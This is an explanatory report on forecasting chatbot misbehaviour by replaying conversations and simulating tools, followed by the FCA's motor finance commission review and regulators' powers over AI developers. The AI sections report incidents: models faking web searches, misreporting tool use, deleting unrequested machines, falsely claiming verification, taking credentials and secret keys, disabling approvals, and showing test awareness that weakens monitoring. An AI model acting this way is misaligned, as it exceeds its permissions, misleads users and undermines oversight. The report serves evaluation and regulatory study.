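OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved unacceptable content or treatment of users, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine mostly involved dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

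The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before the team looked at the results, so the researchers could not adjust these forecasts to fit the outcome.

Half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the actual rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast that close would be between about 7 and 15. Across the three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 5 to 10 the same as one from 50 to 100.

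The correlation is less impressive than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

A harder test of the method is whether it can predict what will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. These prompts covered only nine kinds of unacceptable content. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts seven times (54%). Three of the prompts' six failures involved extremism, where no model had given a bad reply to them, so they could not show a change. The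 simulation's one failure was on sexual content, where OpenAI would have used it to forecast a fall for GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming no change. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no smaller on the measure OpenAI had chosen in advance. It did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and worse in most of the other nine. Looking only at the categories that changed favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly there, and nobody knows in advance which categories will change.

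Some of the individual forecasts show how uneven the results were:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

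These forecasts would have warned a developer that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools three times as often, but not that it would encourage emotional reliance more than twice as often. Users and their families had already been complaining about that kind of harm for a year.

### Calculator hacking

ChatGPT can use a browser tool to search the web. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, started using this tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and treats it as a form of reward hacking, presumably because training had rewarded the model for searching. The result may well be right, but a user who sees that ChatGPT has searched the web may believe it came from a source.

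This was the only significant new kind of misalignment known to OpenAI in ChatGPT conversations during the period it studied. The automated audit detected the behaviour when OpenAI's researchers replayed GPT-5 conversations to GPT-5.1. GPT-5 had not behaved this way, so the method can expose a fault absent from the original conversations.

However, OpenAI ran this audit only after release, by which time it knew about calculator hacking. Running it before release would have caught the problem. Williams and colleagues regard the result as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

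OpenAI forecast that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any large difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the biggest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the replayed model ran on different software from the one in ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed the problem. Any developer that replays conversations can run the same check before trusting a forecast.

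In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with that model, OpenAI says it saw no calculator hacking when it replayed conversations to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the simulation had also shown very little of it in GPT-5.4. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 either, because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. A developer that keeps improving its method may never find out whether the last version worked, unless it keeps that version running long enough to check.

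### What a million conversations can miss

If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of one million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations, and the audit would still have to recognise the failure. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a service handled a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit could happen almost 5,000 times a day.

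To check for new kinds of failure in GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 real conversations, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out a new failure that affected more than about 2.9 replies in 100,000. The 3/*n* rule for samples in which no cases are found would give about 0.4 in 100,000, but it assumes that reviewers never overlook a case. Neither figure is much use for kinds of failure that the AI auditor does not classify as failures.

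The audit also looked only for new forms of misalignment. ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often during the same months, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but OpenAI does not list this among the new failures it found. An auditor asked to describe any change between two models, harmful or not, might have noticed the habit sooner.

A developer can look for rare failures with a risk-weighted sample, as pension reviewers do, but this helps only if the developer knows where to expect them.

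OpenAI also sampled only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, employees' chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, its coding tool Codex and everything that came through the API. The published rates therefore exclude refund requests to a shop's chatbot if it uses an OpenAI model through the API. They probably also exclude most requests for help with a tenancy agreement, because people are likely to attach the document.

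Finally, people may use a new model differently from the old one. Someone who has learned that ChatGPT cannot book flights will not ask it to, so last month's conversations will contain few examples of bookings that go wrong. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to it, and warned that the results reflected one point in time because the mix of conversations keeps changing. Using the most recent conversations helps, but they cannot include requests people have not yet thought to make.

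### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers cannot normally see a company's conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. To test whether this works, Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations to five OpenAI models and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use.

The WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues reported an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in a given category about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An outside body could use WildChat to distinguish common faults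 from rare ones, but should be careful about announcing that a fault has doubled.

When Sheahan and Carroll replayed the WildChat messages to GPT-5.1, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in real use, even though people wrote the messages to much weaker models and about two thirds of the conversations contain no more than two user messages. An outside group with this data could have found the behaviour without OpenAI's help, provided it could see which tools the model was using.

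Judges use a model's reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake, but outsiders usually cannot read it. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model wrote in its reasoning that it was guessing.

WildChat was far less useful for six kinds of misbehaviour in agent work, where a model uses tools to carry out a task. These include inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have finished something. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. These six make up most of the misalignment categories, so that figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6-fold for misalignment. The two were probably calculated differently. WildChat clearly works worse for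 agents, but it is unclear how much worse.

Even this comparison used ChatGPT conversations, where agent work is much less common than in Codex. Nobody has shown that WildChat can predict how a coding agent will behave, or measured how well it works for other companies' models. To find out, those companies would have to compare its results with their own private data.

### Simulating the systems that agents use

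Agents are difficult to replay because their work depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read hundreds of files, run programs and send requests to other computers. By the time OpenAI replays the task, some of those files will have changed. OpenAI also cannot safely give an unreleased model access to live systems, because the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict.

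OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent asks to open a file or run a command, the simulator supplies the result. It has the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to some outside services.

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge saw a real and a simulated version of the same piece of work and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

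Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used this method to compare it with GPT-5.5. A monitor scored misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. When OpenAI's employees used the new model for their own work, the monitor recorded an increase of similar size, which is some evidence that the simulation works for agents too.

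The system card summarises three incidents, which appear to come from this monitoring of employees' real work rather than from the simulation:

- A user told the model to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. It could not find them, so without asking it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later admitted that some unsaved work might have been lost.
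- The model wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew that this was untrue. The script had simply been given the expected answer.
- When a job could not read its files, the model searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running, but had not authorised this.

A measure of completed tasks might have counted the second and third cases as successes, since the user got a finished draft and a restarted job. Someone had to look at how the model did the work to see what was wrong.

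OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The monitor flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies at level 3 or above and 34 of Astra's, a difference too large to be due to chance. But it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials, so a developer that looked only at the totals would have missed that this problem was getting worse.

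The published examples of Astra's misbehaviour do come from the simulation. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why people were receiving duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour and fix failing software tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the user's chat, code and task systems, and turned off the requirement to approve each action. The user might have been pleased with the helper and never looked at its permissions.

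Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer flags at level 3. A harder problem is that the monitor relies partly on the model's reasoning, which OpenAI found is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in Astra than in its predecessor. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor now misses more misbehaviour. It is less likely to miss obvious damage such as deleted data, which shows up in the model's actions, than a false claim that looks like an honest mistake.

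## Thematic reviews: one question put to many firms

In a thematic review, which the FCA also calls a multi-firm review, a regulator puts the same question to many firms and compares the answers. A firm can measure outcomes, read complaints and reassess its own files without outside help, but it can't see how its customers fare compared with its competitors' customers, because competitors don't share their records. The regulator can make that comparison because it can demand records from all the firms.

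A review usually has seven steps:

1. Choose a market, ideally one where customers pay little attention to the product or cannot easily compare prices.
2. Ask a few broad questions.
3. Demand documents and data. Contracts and policies show what firms promised or intended, and records of individual sales show what customers got.
4. Drop the questions that have reassuring answers, and collect more evidence on the worst risks.
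5. Compare the firms, allowing for differences between their customers.
6. Publish the findings, so that firms outside the sample can check themselves.
7. Follow up with individual firms, change the rules if necessary, and later measure whether customers are better off.

### Four questions about car loans

The FCA announced a review of motor finance in April 2017. It thought customers might come to harm because a buyer's mind is mostly on the car and the loan comes second, which had also helped dealers sell poor GAP insurance. In July the FCA set out four questions:

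- Do lenders properly check that customers can afford the loan?
- Do the commissions that lenders pay to dealers create conflicts of interest, and do firms manage them?
- Is the information clear enough for customers to understand the risks?
- Have lenders allowed for a fall in the value of used cars?

The second question shows that the FCA already suspected commissions. It did not know whether they were costing customers anything, or how much.

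It began by reading contracts from 2013 to 2016 between some of the largest lenders, with about 45% of the market, and their top dealers. The contracts contained four main types of commission:

| Type | Who sets the interest rate | What the dealer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing difference in charges | Dealer, above the lender's minimum | A share of the interest above the minimum |
| Reducing difference in charges | Dealer, below the lender's maximum | Less commission the further the rate falls below the maximum |
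| Scaled | Dealer, usually within a narrower range | A fee that varies with the rate, within limits |
| Flat fee | Lender | The same fee for every loan |

If a lender's minimum rate is 5% and the dealer charges 9% on a £10,000 four-year loan, the customer pays about £890 more in interest than at the minimum rate. A dealer who keeps half of that earns about £445 for choosing the higher rate, and the customer may never learn that the dealer had a choice.

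The contracts showed that dealers had a reason to charge more, but not that they did so. In March 2018 the FCA published its early findings. It was satisfied that the largest lenders were managing the risk of falling car prices, so it dropped that question and kept the other three. It then collected about 1,000 loan agreements, covering January 2017 to July 2018, from 20 lenders that together had about 60% of the market. It also sent lenders a questionnaire and carried out the 122 mystery shopping visits.

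### Why the flat fees mattered

A lender that paid only discretionary commission, which depended on an interest rate the dealer could set, might notice that its high-commission loans also had high interest rates. But it couldn't compare them with loans where the dealer had nothing to gain from a higher rate. The FCA could, because other lenders paid flat fees.

The FCA first looked at how closely commission and interest costs moved together. A weak link would have suggested that dealers had little discretion or that lenders were limiting how they used it. The link was much stronger for the two difference-in-charges models than for flat fees.

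That could still have had an innocent explanation, such as dealers earning more on loans to riskier customers. So the FCA used a statistical model to compare loans that were alike in other respects. It controlled for:

- the size of the lender and the dealer, and the type of dealer
- the customer's age, income and credit score
- the type, size and length of the loan, and its size relative to the value of the car.

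Lenders score credit on different scales, so the FCA first adjusted their scores with data from credit reference agencies.

With these controls, an extra £1 of commission under the reducing model was associated with an extra £1.30 of interest, according to the FCA's *Motor finance discretionary commission models and consumer credit commission disclosure* (2019). Results for the increasing model were similar. The association was weaker for scaled commission and absent for flat fees.

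On a typical £10,000 loan under the reducing model, a borrower paid about £1,100 (50%) more interest over four years if the commission was at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th. This figure is not the average overcharge.

Credit scores provided a separate test, because people with better scores normally get lower rates. The score accounted for about 69% of the variation in interest rates among flat-fee loans, but almost none among loans with reducing commission. Part of this difference may reflect the mix of customers. Flat fees were most common among people with poor credit, and difference-in-charges models among those in the middle, and a score explains less of the variation when customers' scores are similar. But a figure close to zero is hard to explain by customer mix alone.

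The FCA also considered whether dealers received their higher commission for doing more work, such as checking the finances of riskier customers. It found no sign of this. Commission followed credit scores more closely under flat fees than under the models that gave dealers discretion.

### From 1,000 loans to £300 million a year

To estimate the total cost, the FCA asked what customers would have paid if commissions had been at flat-fee levels. In an invented example, a dealer earns £900 on a loan with reducing commission, but would have earned £500 at a flat fee. Multiplying the extra £400 by 1.3 gives an estimated £520 of extra interest. The FCA made this calculation for the loans in its sample, scaled the result up to each lender's whole business and added up the lenders' totals.

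The total was £300 million a year across 560,000 customers, or about £540 each. Increasing commission accounted for about £150 million, reducing commission for £80 million and scaled commission for £70 million. A further extrapolation to the whole market raised the estimate to about £500 million and 924,000 customers.

These estimates rest on a sample of 1,000 loans, only about 50 per lender, and the lenders supplied the loans themselves, although the FCA had asked for a representative selection. The analysis also didn't control for discounts on the car. A dealer who expects to earn £900 from the loan can afford to take £300 off the price, and a customer who took that deal lost less than the interest suggests. The FCA expected a ban on discretionary commission to save customers only about £165 million a year, a third of its estimate of the harm, because not all of the harm would turn into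 equivalent savings.

Later evidence supports the main finding more strongly than the exact figure. When the FCA repeated the comparison for its redress scheme, with more loans and data from 2017 to 2021, it again found that customers paid more where dealers set the rate. This reduces concerns about the sample size but does less to address concerns about the method, because the same regulator again used flat-fee loans as its baseline.

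By comparing firms, the FCA also corrected some of what they had told it. Lenders said they capped interest rates, looked for dealers with unusually high commissions and visited them to check compliance. These controls looked broadly reasonable on paper, but the loan data showed that they were not working well enough. Some lenders thought it was enough that the FCA had authorised a dealer, because they assumed the FCA would monitor the dealer's compliance, but the FCA expected lenders to do this.

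The industry had sometimes claimed that reducing commission was safer for customers than increasing commission, since the dealer could only lower the rate. The FCA found no evidence that it was safer. Australia had banned the increasing model in 2018 but still allowed the reducing one, so copying the Australian rule would have left much of the problem in place in Britain.

### The ban

In October 2019 the FCA proposed to ban all commission that depended on an interest rate the dealer could set. Some lenders had already moved away from it. Others told the FCA that they wanted to stop, but feared that dealers would take their business to lenders that still paid it. Talking to several lenders showed the FCA that they were waiting for each other to stop, and that a rule for everyone would solve this. A supervisor who talked to only one might have concluded that the lender needed better controls.

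The FCA considered banning commission altogether but decided this would be disproportionate. Dealers could still earn flat fees, or commission based on the size of the loan.

The ban took effect on 28 January 2021, almost four years after the FCA announced the review and 22 months after it published the final report. At £500 million a year, those 22 months would have cost customers about £900 million, though probably somewhat less because some lenders changed their terms early.

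### Complaints, courts and compensation

The ban applied only to new loans. People who already had a loan had to complain, first to the lender and then to the ombudsman. Barclays asked a court to review one of the ombudsman's decisions. In January 2024 the FCA paused the deadlines for answering these complaints while it worked out what lenders owed. The FCA's *Legal challenges to motor finance compensation scheme* calls this pause unprecedented.

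In October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled for borrowers in three cases about commission that dealers had not properly disclosed. The Supreme Court reversed much of that ruling on 1 August 2025 (date from A&O Shearman's *UK FCA final policy introducing a motor finance redress scheme*, 2026). But it found that one borrower, Marcus Johnson, had been in an unfair relationship with his lender.

By then the FCA was running a much larger review. It had collected data on agreements from 34 lenders and, with an outside reviewer, examined 4,041 customer files. According to the FCA's *Diagnostic report* (2025), none of the files with discretionary commission showed that anyone had told the customer about the arrangement. The mystery shoppers had left before signing, but the files suggest that dealers did not explain the commission arrangement later in the sale either.

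On 30 March 2026 the FCA (2026) confirmed a compensation scheme for loans taken out between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024. It covers 12.1 million agreements, at an average of £829 each. The FCA expects 75% of eligible customers to take part, which gives:

12.1 million × 0.75 × £829 ≈ £7.5 billion

Running the scheme would cost firms another £1.6 billion, for a total of £9.1 billion. The FCA estimates that dealing with the complaints without a scheme would cost over £6 billion more.

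About 90,000 customers whose cases closely resemble Johnson's would get back all the commission plus interest. The others would get the average of the commission and their estimated loss, plus interest, but a cap would reduce the payment in about one case in three. To estimate the loss, the FCA again compared loans with discretionary commission to flat-fee loans. It decided that interest rates on agreements since April 2014 should have been 17% lower, so a customer who paid 10% should have paid 8.3%. It chose 21% for older loans, because records are poorer and the more harmful kinds of commission seem to have been more common.

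### The challenge to the calculation

The finance arms of Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, Crédit Agricole's car finance business and the consumer group Consumer Voice have challenged the scheme in the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears such cases. The lenders accuse the FCA of "working backwards" to justify compensation (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*). The FCA says the scheme is lawful.

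In July 2026 the tribunal suspended parts of the scheme, with both sides' agreement. Lenders must still gather data and write to some customers who are owed nothing, but they need not calculate or pay compensation until the case ends. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027. Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027* reports that the tribunal chose the later dates partly to make the FCA disclose more about its calculations.

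On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated the 17%. Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors and asks Barclays to pause settlement* that the correction should change the figure by less than one percentage point in either direction and the average payment by less than £10. Even if the change affected every customer expected to take part, the total would be less than £100 million of the £7.5 billion. The FCA still asked Barclays to pause the full and final settlements it had been offering customers.

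Errors like this are a particular danger in comparisons between firms, because the comparison depends on putting each loan in the right group. If analysts count some discretionary loans as flat-fee loans, the two groups will look more alike than they are and the estimated harm will be too small. The FCA found its mistake while preparing its reply to the challengers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026). It would probably have been cheaper to have a second team sort a sample of the loans before the FCA announced the 17%.

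If the FCA wins and nobody appeals, it expects payments to begin in 2027. If it loses, it may tell lenders to handle complaints one at a time, and customers who do not complain may then get nothing. A revised scheme might not pay anyone until 2028 or later, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*.

### What the 2019 report missed

The scheme covers agreements dating back to 2007, while the review began with contracts from 2013. The FCA had only regulated consumer lending since April 2014, so it had some reason to concentrate on recent loans. But the 2019 report estimated only the annual cost of commission, not the total for previous years. Multiplying the annual figure of £500 million by the 12 years from 2007 to 2019 gives £6 billion. This estimate is crude, because the market had grown and commission terms had changed, but it would have shown the FCA that past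 harm could run to billions of pounds and given it a reason to tell lenders to preserve their old records.

The scheme also treats two other arrangements as potentially unfair if the customer did not know about them. One is high commission, defined as at least 39% of the total cost of credit and 10% of the loan. The 2019 report found that the highest commissions were about £2,000 above the average under models that gave dealers discretion, compared with £700 under flat fees. But the FCA treated this spread as an incentive for dealers to raise interest rates, and did not ask whether a very large commission was a problem in itself.

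The design of the comparison made this easy to overlook. On a £5,000 loan with £1,500 in interest and charges, for example, a flat £700 payment from the lender to the dealer is 47% of the cost of credit and 14% of the loan, so it counts as high commission under the scheme. In 2019 the same loan would have been in the FCA's baseline group. A comparison between groups can show how much worse one is than the other, but any harm they share cancels out. To find such harm, a regulator needs an outside standard, as the FCA did with GAP insurance.

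The redress calculation has a related weakness. The FCA applies its 17% and 21% to loans that had only high commission or a tie, although it derived the 17% from the effect of discretionary commission. The FCA says there are relatively few such loans.

A tie is a contract that gives one lender exclusive rights to a dealer's customers, or a right of first refusal, which is the first chance to make each loan. Customers may think the dealer is looking for the best offer when the contract requires the dealer to favour one lender. The 2019 report mentions a rule that dealers must make clear whether they work exclusively with particular lenders, but it contains no finding about ties. The FCA had been reading contracts between lenders and dealers, where such clauses appear, but it had asked about commission and reported on that.

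When reviewers later looked for rights of first refusal in 570 files with discretionary commission, they found them in 164, or 29%. The files were often incomplete:

| Right of first refusal | Files |
|---|---|
| In the contract, and the customer was told | 16 |
| In the contract, and the customer was not told | 77 |
| In the contract, but disclosure documents missing | 71 |
| Unclear whether there was one | 119 |
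| None found | 287 |

The FCA used the 77 clear cases, about 14% of the files, to estimate how many loans involved an undisclosed tie. That share is a minimum, and it would rise to 47% if every unclear case also involved one. The true share is probably well below 47% but unlikely to be as low as 14%, because customers had not been told in most of the files where reviewers could check.

The 2019 team does not deserve all the blame for this. The Supreme Court had not yet ruled on Johnson's case, and a tie may have looked like an ordinary business arrangement. But a review can guard against this problem with little extra work. While some reviewers look for the terms the review is about, another can take a random sample of the contracts and list every clause that affects what the customer pays or which firms she can choose from, whether or not anyone has asked about it. The list will be useful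 if the review's question later turns out to have been too narrow.

### The culture review that the FCA abandoned

A thematic review can also fail before it produces any findings. After a series of scandals, including one over payment protection insurance, the FCA planned to study culture in banks. It dropped the study in December 2015 because each bank was approaching the subject differently.

The motor finance review depended on differences between firms, but the FCA could record those differences for each loan and measure the result for every customer in pounds. Banks that want to improve their culture, by contrast, might rewrite their values, change how they pay managers or set up a whistleblower hotline. A regulator that asks each bank to describe its efforts will have no common measure to show which ones worked.

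The motor finance review had a milder version of this problem. The FCA asked 20 lenders how they checked that customers could afford their loans. Five lenders' processes appeared broadly in line with the rules, seven seemed generally satisfactory but had gaps, and eight lenders gave too little detail for the FCA to judge. The FCA might have learned more by asking each lender for 50 loan applications, including rejected ones, and checking what the lender knew about the applicant's income and spending when it made each decision.

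The FCA could have narrowed the question about culture in a similar way. It could have asked every bank what share of its sales staff's pay depended on sales, or how many employees had reported concerns in the past year and what had happened to those employees since. Even then it would have had to interpret the answers carefully, because a bank where nobody reports anything may have no problems, or its staff may be afraid to speak.

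## Asking one question of many AI developers

To repeat the motor finance review with AI developers, a regulator would need legal power to demand their records, a question that all of them can answer, records that mean the same thing at every company, and enough developers to compare. So far, financial regulators have mostly reviewed the banks and insurers that use AI, because they already have power over those firms.

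### Reviews of firms that use AI

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) chose 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms that it thought likely to be using AI. It asked what uses affecting consumers they had in operation or development in December 2023, read their policies, and met 12 of them in June 2024. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) covers 624 uses. It also groups the firms by how much they used AI and how mature their AI governance was, meaning their policies, controls and lines of responsibility:

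| | Mature governance | Weak or no AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant AI use | 8 firms | 2 firms |
| Low AI use | 4 firms | 9 firms |

One firm used an AI model to help predict which loan applicants would default. About ten months after launch, an internal report called the model a "black box", said the firm could not explain how its variables affected an applicant's score, and criticised the lack of monitoring. The firm kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler model.

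ASIC could learn this from documents. But it did not test how any of the AI systems affected customers, so the review does not show whether this model turned away people who could have repaid their loans. To find out, ASIC could have asked each lender for a month of applications and had reviewers reassess a random sample of the refusals.

Even counting the uses was difficult. Some firms listed each use on its own line, while some larger firms put several on one line. ASIC mostly counted lines, so a firm with 30 lines might use AI more than a firm with 100. For 13% of the uses in operation, ASIC could not establish the kind of model, sometimes because a supplier had not told the firm.

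The review probably also overstates how fast AI use was growing. Firms reported 42 uses that dated from 2021, 86 from 2022 and 136 from 2023. But these counts leave out systems that firms had already scrapped, and firms had more time to scrap the older ones.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed selected banks in mid-2024. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes good practice in areas such as listing all AI uses, testing models before launch and monitoring them afterwards. Because the review was meant to collect good practice, it is weak evidence of how many banks fell short. The banks mostly used generative AI to help staff, so there was little customer experience of it to study. But they already used older kinds of AI to detect fraud, and a regulator could have asked how many honest customers had their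 payments blocked.

By late 2025 Australian firms were trying out or introducing AI in claims handling, loan processing and conversations with customers. Australia's prudential regulator examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees (APRA, 2026). It found that boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations and that few firms monitored their models continuously. Like the other two reviews, this one focused on firms' controls and did not set out to measure what happened to customers.

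APRA also criticised firms for checking AI with samples and one-off tests, which it considers ill suited to models that change over time. This objection is stronger against one-off tests than against sampling, because a firm that reads 300 random conversations every month can see a fault becoming more common, provided the fault is not too rare.

In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms try out AI products with the regulator's support. The publication is meant to help firms apply existing rules, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reports that the FCA is concerned about dependence on suppliers, and Prickett (2026), in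 *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, says the FCA urges firms to focus on consumer outcomes. These examples can show firms what to avoid, but not how common each failing is.

The FCA may learn more about outcomes from AI Live Testing, in which firms try AI under real-world conditions. The FCA (2026) has announced a second group of firms, which began testing in April. It plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, according to FF News (2026). But firms apply to take part, and those with the weakest controls seem least likely to apply.

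### Fifteen models and an OpenAI judge

OpenAI came closest to an outcome review across AI developers when Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 public WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They found nearly the same ranking as Anthropic's Petri. OpenAI did not need its competitors' records, because anyone can pay to send questions to their models. It also avoided ASIC's problem of inconsistent records, because every model received the same prompts and the same judge read all the replies.

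The companies disagree about what a model should refuse to do, so Sheahan and Carroll did not give OpenAI's list of faults to the judge, GPT-5.4.

The researchers hid from the judge which company's model had written each reply. The judge, itself an OpenAI model, could still have favoured OpenAI's models, because they follow policies similar to its own and may give answers that it rates as reasonable. Switching to another OpenAI judge changed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models, but both judges could share this preference.

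The match with Petri is better evidence against serious bias, since a competitor developed that tool. But the researchers had to infer the names of some of the 11 shared models from release dates. Both methods also rated newer models as better, which might explain most of their agreement. They could still disagree about two models released in the same month.

A fairer test would use a judge from each of the four companies. If each judge rated its own company's models higher than the other three judges did, the difference would give a rough estimate of the bias. People could then read a sample of the replies the judges disagreed on.

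The sample was also too small to compare models on rare faults. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in about 32 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies. At that rate, 10,000 replies would contain about three cases, and a model with half the rate could easily have as many by chance.

### Who can demand the data

OpenAI's comparison used old public prompts. A regulator needs developers' own records to find out what happens to today's users. Its power to demand those records depends on the country and the kind of AI.

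In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, to monitor how the systems perform in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A supervisor relying on either article would need to check which date now applies to a given system.

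*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for signs of such monitoring in 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The organisation responsible had detected only 24 (5%) through its own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had revealed the rest. The true share detected internally is probably higher, because faults that companies find and fix quietly may never appear in a public database.

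The researchers also report that 77% of the incidents showed no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. This figure does not show how many companies broke the law, because a computer searched public reports for signs of monitoring, and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed. Incidents that companies found themselves scored far better on Article 72 (87.5% at least partly compliant, compared with 5.3%), but the scoring took into account how each incident came to light.

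General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under a separate part of the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from their developers to check compliance, and to evaluate the models itself. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to track and report serious incidents involving their most capable models. The Commission's powers are the closest existing equivalent to the FCA's power over lenders, because it could send the same request to every large developer that sells in Europe. But it would have to tie the request to a duty in the Act, so a general question about bad advice might be hard to justify.

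California takes a narrower approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm that AI causes in use, and suggested that existing regulators could act on some of the reports. Since January 2026, the law that followed has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, so the state would not normally receive reports of a chatbot that encourages delusions.

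In the United States, the FTC can use its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Because the FTC is investigating possible violations, the companies have good reason to answer cautiously, and the public may never see their answers.

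The FTC can also study a market without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. This is much closer to a thematic review, because the companies must all answer the same questions.

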